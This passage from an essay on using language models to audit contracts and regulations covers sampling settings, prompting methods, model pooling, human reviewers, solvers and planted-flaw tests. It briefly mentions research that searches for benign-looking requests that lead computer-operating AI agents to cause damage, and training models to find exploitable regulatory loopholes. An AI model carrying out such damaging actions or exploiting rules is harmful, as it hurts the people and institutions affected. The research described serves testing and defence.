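A prompt that raises the chance from 2% to 10% saves about 90 answers and most of the checking. In the bottom row, the model lacks something it needs, such as a statute it never learned about or a second reading of "opened", and more samples won't supply it.

The code audits by Simecek and colleagues suggest that repeated runs find many flaws that a single run misses, but not all of them. On average, one run found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four. Without a briefing on the code, all 40 runs by ten models missed the same 16 of 95 flaws, compared with 11 when the models had a briefing. The briefing explained how data moved through the program and could include search results from other files, so some flaws may have needed more information rather than more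 attempts. The evidence for this is weak, because the briefing's effect on the models' overall recall was small and uncertain.

### Temperature and cut-offs

Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more common, including wrong ones. Two other settings remove unlikely words before the random draw. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a set total and discards the rest. Min-p discards every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's.

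Suppose a model is about to name the main problem in the shop's returns policy, and each problem's name is a single word. The nucleus total is 90% and the min-p fraction is 0.1.

| Problem named | Temperature 1 | With nucleus | With min-p | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2 with nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Opened" has no definition | 62% | 65% | 70% | 38% | 41% |
| Right to cancel against ban on returns | 18% | 19% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
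| Split orders | 9% | 9% | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Bundles | 6% | 6% | Cut | 12% | 13% |
| Game that unlocks too late | 3% | Cut | Cut | 8% | 9% |
| A spelling mistake that isn't there | 2% | Cut | Cut | 7% | Cut |

At temperature 1, both cut-offs remove the game along with the imaginary spelling mistake, which narrows the search. They are more useful at high temperatures, where they can remove some of the nonsense. But a cut-off depends only on probability, so it can't separate an unusual flaw from an equally unusual error. At temperature 2, min-p would keep all six.

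The evidence for min-p is weak. Jiang and colleagues tried it, found that models' answers stayed very similar, and concluded that developers need to solve the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this was a poor test because nobody has shown that min-p increases diversity. They point to a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors, which found no advantage over ordinary or nucleus sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. Slocum and colleagues are a little more favorable, reporting that cut-offs like min-p can improve that balance at high temperatures.

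In Slocum's experiments, a small model set to a high temperature (1.4) wrote non-words such as "felded" and drifted into fragments of computer code. Users of newer models may not be able to raise the temperature. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had to leave out its high-temperature tests for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 because users cannot change either model's temperature when it reasons before answering.

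### Asking for unlikely flaws

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, change the request instead. Their prompt asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, and can ask for only the less likely ones. A version for the returns policy might read:

> Here is a shop's returns policy: "Customers may cancel within 14 days of delivery. Opened items cannot be returned. Digital items are delivered at purchase." Give five possible flaws in it. For each flaw, describe an order that exposes it, and state the probability that you would name that flaw if asked for only one. Choose flaws with probabilities below 0.10.

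The model might then skip "opened" and list the bundle and the unreleased game. It generates the probabilities as text, like the rest of the answer, rather than reading them from its internal numbers. The probabilities also don't show whether a flaw is real, since a genuine loophole and an invented one could both get 0.03.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a post-trained model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but that asking for a range of jokes produces variety because a varied set is the typical response to that request. When they asked models to name a US state, ordinary prompts kept producing California and Texas. When they asked for a range of states with probabilities, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large body of training text.

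In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much measured diversity as an ordinary prompt. Poems by Tülu 3 had a diversity score of 45% before post-training. After preference training, the score was 11% with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with the method. The method also produced a wider range of correct answers to questions that had at least 20, and nearly all its answers were right. This test is the closest to a rule audit, but its questions were simple and needed no reasoning.

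Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. When people rated how different two jokes were from each other, on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary prompts scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and lists with probabilities 3.01. The probabilities mattered more for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

Later tests are mixed. Geng and colleagues counted only answers with quality scores above 95% of the average for ordinary answers, and found that plain lists often produced more diverse answers than Verbalized Sampling. They suggest that their results differ from the earlier ones because they tuned the length of the lists and drew up to 512 answers to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues drew 30 in their writing tests.

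In another test, *Creative Priming* (2026) drew 64 answers to each prompt from four models. Verbalized Sampling gave more variety than the paper's own method on all four, but it scored lower on quality than ordinary prompts on both OpenAI models. Scores fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues had also seen quality drop with the basic version of their prompt, though less in larger models. Asking the larger models to reason first avoided the drop.

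*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports a more favorable result. It searched for harmless-looking requests that make computer-operating AI agents do damage. Verbalized Sampling over several turns made the starting points for the search more varied, especially with stronger models. The paper compared this with generating one starting point at a time, so asking for a plain list might have worked as well.

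For an audit, these results support asking for many flaws in one answer. They give less reason to expect much from the probabilities.

### Roles and dice

A prompt can also assign the model a role. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, using 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

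With the poet prompt, the answers' embeddings spread in more directions, raising a measure of this spread from 44 to 120. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers that could be classified, down from 48%. But the number of different ideas, weighted by how common each was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers with no classifiable idea also roughly doubled, to around 40%. The researchers did not establish whether the quality of the answers suffered.

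The study also compared the models with one another, which matters more for shared blind spots. The rewordings made each model's own answers more varied, but they did less to make the models differ from one another, and one of the three measures showed no such effect. If every institution gave its auditor the same role, each audit might cover more ground and still overlap heavily with the others.

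Someone also has to think of a useful role, such as a parcel thief for the returns policy. Drawing roles at random from a large collection reduces that problem.

Geng and colleagues' own method, Gacha Decoding, has the model supply the possibilities and leaves the choice to chance. It works in four steps:

1. The model lists the decisions that will shape its answer.
2. It lists options for the first decision, and software picks one at random.
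3. It lists options for the next decision in light of that choice, and so on.
4. It writes an answer that fits all the choices.

In an audit of the returns policy, the first pick might be digital goods and the second a purchase before release. The model would then look for a flaw in how the policy handles digital goods bought before release, a case it might never have considered if asked for flaws in general. This resembles filling the cells of a grid in quality-diversity search, except that the model defines the grid during the search.

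With Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 answers produced this way were as varied as 256 from plain lists. When asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, Claude sometimes wrote in the second person with this method, but it always used the third person with the others. It could presumably have used the second person all along, but the other prompts never led it to do so. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, and none of the tests involved finding errors. The dice can also only pick from the options that the model lists.

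### Four searches of the same rules

SocioHack directly compares search methods on written rules. Liu and colleagues gave each method the same model, Qwen3-30B, and allowed it 60 plans for each rule system.

- Repeated sampling drew all 60 plans from the same prompt.
- Prompting with patches added a new rule to the prompt after each loophole that worked, so the model could see what was already closed.
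- Evolutionary prompting started with a set of plans, had the model combine and alter two of them, and kept the highest scorers.
- Reinforcement learning changed the model itself after each round.

| Method | Recall, real regulations | Recall, planted loopholes in realistic settings | Recall, planted loopholes in invented worlds | Precision, real regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 54% | 44% | 61% | 84% |
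| Prompting with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% | 79% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53% | 52% | 59% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% | 91% |

Plain repetition did surprisingly well, beating both of the more elaborate prompting methods on real regulations and every other method in invented worlds.

Telling the model which loopholes were already closed lowered recall on real regulations by 11 points compared with repetition. Liu and colleagues explain that without training, the model stays close to what it would have written anyway. That explains why recall didn't improve, but not why it fell. Recall may have fallen because the patches were binding rules, so a broadly worded patch could also have closed loopholes that were still on the answer key. An ordinary audit that asks the model not to repeat earlier findings wouldn't have this problem. The result is therefore a reason to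 test such prompts before relying on them, but it doesn't prove that they fail.

Evolutionary prompting had a different weakness, which was that its strategies were less feasible. On real regulations, Gemini 3 Flash gave them an average feasibility rating of 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.8 for strategies from reinforcement learning. It rated them much higher for severity (2.9 against 1.9). Liu and colleagues attribute this combination to invented details about institutions. Selecting for high scores had produced loopholes that would be alarming if they worked but probably would not work, and reviewers might spend a lot of time on them.

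The ranking changes from column to column, and the comparison used only one model. But what the model learned from training on real regulations seems to carry over to planted loopholes. Its best saved version found over 15 percentage points more of them than models trained directly on planted loopholes. That version was chosen after the results were in, so a user couldn't count on a gain that large.

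### Training for variety

In standard RLHF, one penalty weight controls both how far the model may move from its starting point and how concentrated its answers become. Slocum and colleagues separate the two. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximizes

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the model's answers are. Cross-entropy is high when the starting model would have found those answers unlikely. The optimum is

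new probability ∝ (old probability)^(β/α) × exp(reward / α)

When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. In the earlier example with the returns policy, RLHF with a weight of 0.1 gave the loophole a probability of 0.25%. Raising α to 0.2 while keeping β at 0.1 increases that probability to 3.9%. The chance of seeing the loophole at least once in 20 answers rises from 5% to 55%, and the ambiguity in "opened" is still the most common answer, at 75%.

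Raising the temperature of a finished model has a similar aim, but it evens out the probabilities for each word separately, which is how non-words get into the output. Soft Preference Learning evens out the probabilities of whole answers. On the hardest school mathematics problems, a small model trained this way and given 128 attempts solved 10% more than one with standard preference training, and 4% more than the standard model at a higher temperature. Standard training did best on easy and medium problems. If audits behave the same way, a model trained with Soft Preference Learning would be better at finding obscure flaws over many runs, but worse at reporting obvious ones in a single run.

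SocioHack also varied the temperature at which the model wrote plans during training, using three of the real regulations, which cover insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Recall was 0.70 at the usual temperature of 1. It fell to 0.57 at 0.3, where the model explores less, and rose to 0.80 at 1.5. Liu and colleagues tested low temperatures as a way to stop models from learning to exploit rules, and the drop was a modest success for that purpose, but it means an auditor using a low temperature would miss more flaws.

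The effect is uncertain. All the scores for single regulations are multiples of 0.1, which suggests that each has about ten known loopholes. If so, the drop from 0.70 to 0.57 means finding 17 loopholes instead of 21. Changes to other training settings moved recall between 0.63 and 0.73, so differences of a few points may be noise.

Developers can also change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a model's layers to their state before post-training. This made correct answers to open-ended questions more varied, and it still helped when combined with Verbalized Sampling. *PRISM* (2026) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) train models to produce different kinds of answer on demand. But a public body that rents a closed model can't retrain it or swap its layers. It can only change the prompt, run the model again or add another model.

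### Another run or another model

Adding a second model helps little if the user picks it in advance. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored 18 open models on how many distinct, good answers they gave to open-ended questions, as a share of the best possible score. With 50 answers per question, the best single model scored 23.8% on one set. Splitting the 50 answers between the two best models raised this to 25.6%, but on another set it slightly lowered the score. Choosing the best model for each question in hindsight would have given 33.0%. A program trained to predict that choice reached 26.3%.

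Different models have different strengths, but a user can't easily tell in advance which one a question needs. Pooling all the models' findings avoids the choice. In software, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran the same scanning tool twice with each of 24 model configurations. Together, the configurations found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best configuration found 160 of them, and 38 were each found by only one model.

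Pooling models can also cost less than rerunning the best one. Simecek and colleagues found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66 by splitting twelve runs across three inexpensive models, compared with 65 flaws for $128 using four runs of the best single model.

### The cost of checking

Those prices don't include the work of reading the reports. Every method that makes unusual findings more common also tends to produce more mistakes, and most reports in the privacy-policy audits were already false. Longer lists have the same drawback. In the experiments with 18 models, asking for every possible answer at once gave the best coverage, but the answers got worse further down the list.

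Repeated runs can add findings quickly. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical audits of one program produced between 125 and 147 findings each. Together they produced 243 distinct findings, of which only 56 appeared in all ten audits. According to the paper, recall doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of findings.

Tal and colleagues found that when a model reported a flaw that their company's own scanner had also flagged, it did so in all five runs 85% of the time. About half of the reports that matched nothing on the scanner's list appeared in only one run. Some of those could still be real flaws, since the scanner misses some too.

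Discarding every report that appears only once would remove many false reports, but it would also remove some of the rare findings that the extra runs were meant to recover. In the second row of the first table, 114 answers give a 90% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, but only a 67% chance of seeing it at least twice.

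## What finds the flaws that language models miss?

More runs and better prompts can bring up flaws that models rarely mention, but not those they never mention. Finding those takes a check that fails for different reasons than the models do. Candidates include human readers and software that works out a rule's logical consequences. Reviewers can use planted flaws and later disputes to see what a search missed.

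### Lawyers, lay readers and a truckload of bottles

People help most if they miss different flaws than the models do. The law professor David Hoffman describes a relevant experiment in *Contract MadLibs*, a post in the newsletter profhoffman. *Generative Gap Filling*, which Hoffman wrote with Yonathan Arbel, gives the full results of the same study.

Arbel and Hoffman took three real contracts and hid one clause of each. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a dispute that the hidden clause would settle, then chose among four possible outcomes. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, each run 20 times. The public chose correctly 55% of the time, the lawyers and judges 59%, and the models 88%.

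On one contract, only 37.5% of the lawyers answered correctly, compared with 61.6% of the public. A tea company had agreed to buy all its bottles from one manufacturer. It forecast a need for 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them after the manufacturer had made them. The hidden clause required the company to pay for bottles the manufacturer held because of a purchase order or a forecast. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong chose the answer that only a signed purchase order could oblige the company to pay. Their comments showed that they took this common arrangement for the industry default.

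This result comes from one clause, and Arbel and Hoffman recruited the lawyers through alumni contacts. They also admit that the clause is awkwardly written and that another answer was tempting. But the result shows how training can lead reviewers to make the same mistake, since lawyers who all expect the usual term may all overlook a clause that departs from it.

The models did about as well as the public on the bottles. A follow-up question was about the price the manufacturer could charge. The hidden clause let the manufacturer choose between the current market price and the cost of materials plus storage. None of the 84 model runs that reached this question got it right, and 81 chose the price printed in the contract's first section. People did much better, so they can catch something that models consistently miss, although here the question pointed them to the issue.

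The models also made the same mistakes in a larger test on 119 recent commercial contracts. They chose correctly 87% of the time, but all six got the same five contracts wrong. If their errors had been independent, it would have been very unlikely for all six to miss even one contract. In each of the five, the hidden clause reversed a usual market or legal default, according to a classification that Arbel and Hoffman made with a model's help. One license let the buyer pass its rights on to anyone without asking. Across all 119 contracts, the models were right about 94% of the time when the clause followed the default and 60% when it didn't.

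The models and the lawyers therefore seem to share a bias towards the usual term. Nobody gave the 119 contracts to lawyers, who might have missed the same five. Someone who knows how the business works but has no legal training might add more to an audit than a second lawyer.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, software engineers tested more directly whether people make mistakes independently of each other. Some had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. The combined system would be very reliable if the programs failed independently.

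In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

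Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Programmers at different universities shared the faults Knight and Leveson had analyzed by then, so a different place of study gave little protection. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which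 an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Of 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

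That is less than four times the expected number, whereas the students' programs failed together about ten times as often as expected. The AI programs' ratio is lower because one very faulty program accounts for most of the 115 expected failures, not because the programs were more independent. The 21 programs that ever failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

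Combining programs still helped. Taking a majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million tests. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times.

### Calculating contradictions and gaps

Formal methods can find flaws without relying on a reader to notice something odd. Someone translates the rule into logic or code, and a program called an SMT solver then checks whether any case meets a given set of conditions. If one does, the solver gives an example.

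The first two sentences of the shop's returns policy might become:

- **Rule 1:** If no more than 14 days have passed since delivery, the customer may return the item for a refund.
- **Rule 2:** If the customer has opened the item, the customer may not return it.

To find a contradiction, the solver looks for a case where both rules apply, such as a kettle that the customer opened on day 3. To find a gap, it looks for a case where neither applies, such as an unopened kettle on day 20.

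| | Opened | Unopened |
|---|---|---|
| Up to day 14 | Rule 1 allows a return and rule 2 forbids it | Rule 1 allows a return |
| After day 14 | Rule 2 forbids a return | Neither rule applies |

A court would probably decide that the 14-day limit rules out later returns, so the gap may be harmless. But the original list of seven flaws didn't include it. The solver finds the gap because it covers every combination of the two conditions, so nobody has to think of the case first.

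A solver can also find loopholes if someone states what the rule must never allow. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses the example of a tax that should never be negative. The solver looks for a taxpayer who would owe less than zero, and if no such taxpayer is possible, it has proved that the coded rule never produces a negative tax. The shop might want to rule out refunds for items that customers have already used. If the code treats downloads as unopened, the solver would find the customer who watches a film and cancels the next day.

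Software companies already use similar tools. Shapiro recalls that Microsoft began using a model checker, which searches a program's possible behavior for errors, to catch faults in the device drivers that made Windows crash.

Tax and benefit laws suit these methods because they already describe calculations. Catala is a programming language for such laws, in which lawyers and programmers write the code alongside the legal text. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that checks Catala programs. In the paper's example, the tax rate is 20%, but households earning up to $10,000 pay 10% and those with three or more children pay 15%. A low-income household with three children qualifies for both exceptions, so the tool reports a conflict.

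CUTECat finds such cases by running the program on one household and recording which conditions that household met. It then uses a solver to find a household that would change one of those conditions, and repeats this until it has tried every possible path or run out of time. For the full code of French housing benefits, it generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours.

Goutagny and colleagues also planted 20 errors in a version of that code by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing a condition. CUTECat found all 20, taking about half a second on average, but these were the kinds of error it was built to detect. The programs they tested were mature versions of laws already in force, so they didn't expect to find real conflicts in them.

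Translating a law into code can expose mistakes even before a solver runs. *Catala* (2021) coded the French family benefits and compared the result with an existing program, OpenFisca. The two programs differed over a provision that exempts single-child families in overseas territories from an income cap.

US tax law also contains a real contradiction. Married couples who sell their home can exclude up to $500,000 of the profit from tax. Couples who don't meet all the conditions add up a separate limit for each spouse. If they sell early because of a job move, the law reduces whichever limit is "applicable", but doesn't specify which one that is. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes a man who has owned and lived in a house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and he sells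 the house a year later because her job has moved. The couple can exclude $500,000 on one reading of the law and $375,000 on the other.

In *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, Lawsky (2026) used an automated theorem prover to help establish this inconsistency. According to Yadamsuren and colleagues, Lawsky coded both readings and had the software search for cases where they gave different results. A person had to see that the law allowed two readings before the software could find the affected couples. A federal regulation has since settled the matter in favor of the lower figure.

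### What gets lost in translation

A solver checks the translation, not the original text. Rule 1 above treats "cancel" as "return for a refund". If the translator had treated canceling the sale and returning the goods as separate acts, the solver would have found no contradiction. The translation also makes "opened" a simple yes or no, which hides the ambiguity about the shipping carton. And the translation doesn't mention games that customers buy before release, so the solver can't find the flaw involving them.

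Language models can translate the text into formal logic, but this may reintroduce their blind spots. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested five models on real contracts. Adding formal logic made their answers more accurate, but the models still misread the logic, added assumptions of their own, and gave plausible answers without running the solver.

*Closing the Loop* therefore treats a model's translation as unproven. It cites research outside law that had models translate the same text several times and compared the results. This method reached 99% soundness, meaning that wrong results rarely got through. Comparing translations should catch random slips, but if every model misreads "cancel" in the same way, the translations will agree and the solver will use the wrong meaning.

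People can also make mistakes when they translate a law into code because, as Goutagny and colleagues point out, they have to interpret the law, and their interpretation can be wrong. Tools that don't use language models can fail too, and every contradiction that the rule-based tool PolicyLint reported was false. Formal methods are therefore most useful for the parts of a rule that contain dates, amounts and conditions, with a lawyer checking the translation.

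### Flaws planted on purpose

Planting flaws in a document is a way to measure an audit's recall. If an audit finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, its recall on them is 75%. With so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 53% to 89%.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this approach on statistical models that predict how stroke patients will fare. The experiment shows how to interpret such a test, although these models aren't written rules. They planted one flaw in each of 24 prediction models, such as a risk factor that worked backwards, and mixed in 8 models without planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could query each prediction model but couldn't see inside it. It audited each one three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on models that had one (96%).

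GPT-6 Astra found 23 of the 24 flaws in all three runs and the other in none, so the repeats added no information about its recall, and the effective sample size was 24 rather than 72. That gives a range of 80% to 99% for the true recall, whereas 72 independent runs would have given about 88% to 99%.

The test was also fairly easy. The planted flaws were large, and a program that the researchers wrote for these kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest of the reversed risk factors. But the prompt named the three kinds of problem to report, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had mentioned.

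Precision was much lower than recall. Of the 1,089 reported problems the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to count. The researchers found nothing that matched 15% of all 1,089 reports.

Natural flaws in a contract may be harder to find than planted ones because they have already survived the drafters' attempts to remove them. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that software testing may remove unusual faults and leave those that come from common misunderstandings.

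An institution can make the test more realistic by putting back flaws that past amendments or disputes revealed, and by not telling the auditors what kinds to expect. It should also avoid the CLAUSE benchmark's approach of having a language model write all the flaws. Good planted flaws take time to create, though, as the Legal Zero-Days puzzles did.

### Disputes and amendments

An institution can check its audits against the flaws that cause real disputes, which nobody has to invent. It can keep a dated record of each audit and later see whether the audit had reported those flaws.

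If the institution repairs every flaw the audit reports, all later disputes caused by flaws in the original text will be about flaws the audit missed, even if it found 95% of them. So those disputes can reveal a blind spot, but they can't measure recall. A fairer test uses text that nobody repaired, such as an earlier edition of the contract.

Testing models on old rules, as SocioHack did, gives results sooner, but a model may remember the later amendments from its training. Arbel and Hoffman reduced this risk by using recent contracts. Of the 119 contracts in their larger test, 112 were filed after the training data for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended, and both models did about as well on these as on the full set.

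Disputes also give a biased sample of flaws. Arbel and Hoffman note that cases with predictable outcomes tend to settle, so the ones that reach court may be unusually hard. Some disputed gaps are deliberate. According to Hoffman, parties sometimes notice that they disagree on a point and leave it out of the contract to avoid losing the deal. A court usually can't tell such an omission from a mistake, and an audit that reported it would have told the parties nothing new.

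Recall is also hard to estimate from a small number of disputes. If an old contract led to six disputes and the audit finds the cause of four, its measured recall on disputed flaws is 67%, but its true recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Companies that use similar contracts could get better estimates by pooling their records, though few would want to publish their own mistakes.

### Should people see the model's list first?

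None of the studies above tested whether people find fewer new flaws after seeing a model's list. They seem likely to, since a reviewer who has just checked 30 findings may be tired and may assume the model covered everything else. But a list could also help reviewers find more. In *Rainbow Teaming*, attacks that worked in one category led to new ones in others. Similarly, a reviewer who reads about the film trick might think of the unreleased game.

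An experiment could test whether reviewers find more of the flaws a model misses if they start work before seeing the model's list. Researchers would plant flaws in a contract, including some that the list omits, and give every reviewer the same contract and the same total time. Half of the reviewers would see the list at the start, and the other half would see it midway through. The researchers would then count how many of the omitted flaws each group found.

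Until someone runs it, there is another reason for people to read the text before they see the model's list of flaws. If they see the list first, nobody can tell which flaws they would have found without it, so the institution can't measure whether its reviewers catch what the model misses.

### An audit plan for one contract

Suppose a company is about to use a new sales contract with thousands of customers. It could audit the contract as follows:

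1. A lawyer who won't take part in the audit plants 20 flaws in a copy of the contract. Some come from past disputes, and several are missing clauses. The lawyer keeps the list secret.
2. Another lawyer and an employee who handles customer complaints each read the copy alone, before they see any AI findings.
3. Models from three developers audit the copy several times each, one section at a time. For every flaw, they must describe a customer or an order that exposes it.
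4. A programmer and a lawyer translate the rules on deadlines and payments into code, and a solver looks for contradictions and gaps.
5. The company pools all the findings, including those that only one person or one run reported. Two people then judge each finding separately, without knowing where it came from.
6. The readers see the full list and go through the contract once more.
7. The company removes the planted flaws, repairs the real ones and audits the new text. It keeps the records so that it can compare them with later disputes.

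The first lawyer then reveals the 20 planted flaws. Suppose the results before the second reading in step 6 were:

| Who found the planted flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Both the models and the other checks (people or solver) | 8 |
| Only the models | 6 |
| Only the other checks | 3 |
| Nobody | 3 |

The models missed six planted flaws, and the people and the solver caught three of them. This is the best evidence of whether their checks are worth the cost, but with only six flaws, the true share of missed flaws they would catch could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If they had caught none, the company would have reason to try different readers.

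Together, the checks found 17 of the 20 planted flaws, or 85%. Suppose they also found 40 real ones. The number still in the contract depends on how hard the real flaws are to find compared with the planted ones.

| Assumption | Recall on real flaws | Real flaws still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones (best estimate) | 85% | 7 |
| The same, allowing for the small number of planted flaws | 64% to 95% | 2 to 23 |
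| The audit finds real flaws only half as often as planted ones | 32% to 47% | 44 to 85 |

The company should therefore report that between 2 and 85 flaws may remain, not that the audit was 85% complete. Even this range leaves out kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant and nobody found. Planting 100 flaws instead of 20 would narrow the ranges in the second and third rows, but it wouldn't show which row is right. To learn that, the company would need to know how often the same checks find flaws that caused real disputes.
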